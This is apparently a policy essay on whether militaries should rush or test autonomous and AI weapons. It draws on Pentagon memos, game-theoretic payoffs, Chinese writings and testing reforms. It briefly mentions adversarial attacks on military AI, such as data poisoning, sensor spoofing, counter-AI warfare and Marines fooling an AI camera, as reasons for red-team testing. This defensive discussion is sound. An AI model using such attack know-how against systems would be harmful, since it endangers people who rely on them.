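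Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's June memo as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. But the memo also requires reliable and robust systems, and it gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review. Kane and Chaudhry object that it neither named an office responsible for assurance nor funded one.

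The June memo also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says this could bring a major change in policy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Public debate about the directive is mostly about its vague wording on human judgment, but the 2023 version also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. If a new version weakened that requirement, autonomous weapons could reach units before anyone has tested how they handle unfamiliar tactics.

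The pressure for speed continues. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to speed up approvals for weapons that destroy drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the deadline for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The command's approved mission includes adaptation and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment more cheaply than the enemy can replace it.

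### Would both sides rather wait?

The argument's last premise is that each side would prefer mutual testing to mutual rushing. Hegseth's memo casts some doubt on this, because he wants the United States to build on an existing lead. A government that expects to win a race might score mutual rushing at 3.5 and mutual testing at 3. It would then want to rush and have no interest in an offer of mutual restraint.

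China's official position is more cautious. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government urged states to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and avoid seeking absolute military advantage. A government gives up little by making such statements, and they would suit one that thought it was behind.

Chinese experts' writing for domestic readers is better evidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts who thought several technological problems could keep China from benefiting fully from military AI. The Army Engineering University paper showed that some Chinese military researchers also worry that opponents could reconstruct their models. China is reportedly also training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes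 corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms, according to Steckler. China's military has therefore presumably considered that others could do the same to its own systems.

This makes it less likely that Chinese planners regard a rushed system as a reliable way to win, but it doesn't show that China tests its systems thoroughly. Experts who see a weakness may recommend delay, or they may ask for more money to move faster.

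Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, challenged the pursuit of speed more directly in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that technological superiority does not guarantee security, because accidents and unexpected interactions can harm every country, including the leader. If accidents from each rushed system lower both states' payoffs by an average of 0.5, mutual rushing in the original game gives each state 1 instead of 2. Each state still does better by rushing, because it gets 3.5 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the other rushes. Accidents therefore worsen the dilemma without removing it, unless each rushed system lowers both payoffs by more than 1. This helps explain why Danzig recommended shared reporting systems, norms and treaties instead of relying on each country's caution.

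Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition doesn't meet the usual definition of an arms race, which involves unusually rapid growth in military spending or forces. He still warns that believing in a race could lead states to cut corners on testing. In the version of the game where mutual testing is stable, each side tests only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to test. A government that publicly calls AI a race and says speed wins gives its rival a reason to think it is less likely to test.

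Supporters of early deployment could reply that China will judge the United States by the systems it fields, whatever American officials say, and that an American pause would not make China test more. This is a reasonable objection to a one-sided pause but a weaker one to testing, because testing helps the army that does it even if its rival rushes to deploy.

### Testing that improves adoption

Steckler would keep testing but modernise it. Cheap systems with narrow abilities may need only field trials by the units that use them, but complex autonomous platforms need much closer scrutiny. He recommends specialist teams that attack the Pentagon's own systems as an enemy would, including by poisoning training data and fooling sensors. He would also expand simulated and live test ranges, and let soldiers report failing equipment anonymously.

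Much of his case depends on trust. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. As a hypothetical example, if a rushed system reached every unit today but only 40% used it, over two years it would get the equivalent of 9.6 months of use by the whole force. A tested system that arrived six months later and was used by 80% would get 14.4 months. Testing won't always double use, but the example shows how an army can get more use out of a system over two years even if testing delays its release.

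Tests are most informative about new tactics when the opposing team chooses its own methods instead of following a script. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, tactics that few scripted tests would have included. Even a team that chooses its own methods can miss a weakness. If one team in ten would find it, a single team misses it 90% of the time, and ten independent teams all miss it 35% of the time. It takes 22 teams to bring the risk below 10%, so armies need to repeat these tests with different people. Kane and Chaudhry also recommend repeating tests with each new version of a model, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making continuous comparison a regular part of military testing.

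In another review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and collect feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations. The Senate bill would go further by requiring proof that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but it would assign this work to the test office that Hegseth cut in half.

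### Staged fielding

An army can also give a new system to a few units first, then expand its use if it works. This limits the damage from a hidden fault but delays most of the expected benefit. Suppose a new drone model has a 90% chance of raising the hit rate from 35% to 60%, and a 10% chance of a fault that lowers it to 15%. Installing it on every drone raises the expected hit rate by 20.5 percentage points. Installing it on only 5% of drones for the first week raises the fleet's expected hit rate by about one point that week.

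If only hits on enemy targets matter, the army should usually install such an update everywhere. Installing it in stages is worthwhile if a fault could make drones attack civilians, or if engineers would take weeks to notice the fault without other drones still running the old model for comparison. An army can also limit what the system may do instead of how many units have it. The software might at first only suggest targets to an operator, then follow targets the operator has approved, and select its own only after a long record of good suggestions.

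Hegseth's memo calls for continuous field experiments, which would suit this approach. But he also wants the latest models available at every level of the force within 30 days, which leaves little time for several stages.

### Incident channels and international commitments

Incident channels would let rival militaries quickly explain accidents involving autonomous systems to each other. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules and contacts for dangerous encounters at sea, and the proposed "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" would extend this approach to autonomous systems. This could reduce the risk that an accident leads to war. It would do less to slow the race to deploy, because neither side would want to report a failure that the other had not noticed. The other side could use the report to find a weakness.

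Broader commitments are weak or lack the support of important countries. An American-led declaration from 2023 calls for rigorous testing of military AI, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement leaves out nearly all the systems now in use. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on military AI, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Reuters. The Dutch defence minister said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

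A commitment to test would also be hard to verify. States can use satellite images to count missile silos, but not to find out how many disguises engineers tested a model against before release. States could publish their testing standards or let observers watch an exercise with a free-playing opponent, without revealing the model or the detailed results. An observer would learn whether the other side tests seriously. Each side needs that information in the version of the game where mutual testing is stable. In the original prisoner's dilemma, it would not be enough, because each side would still gain by rushing once it knew that the other was testing.
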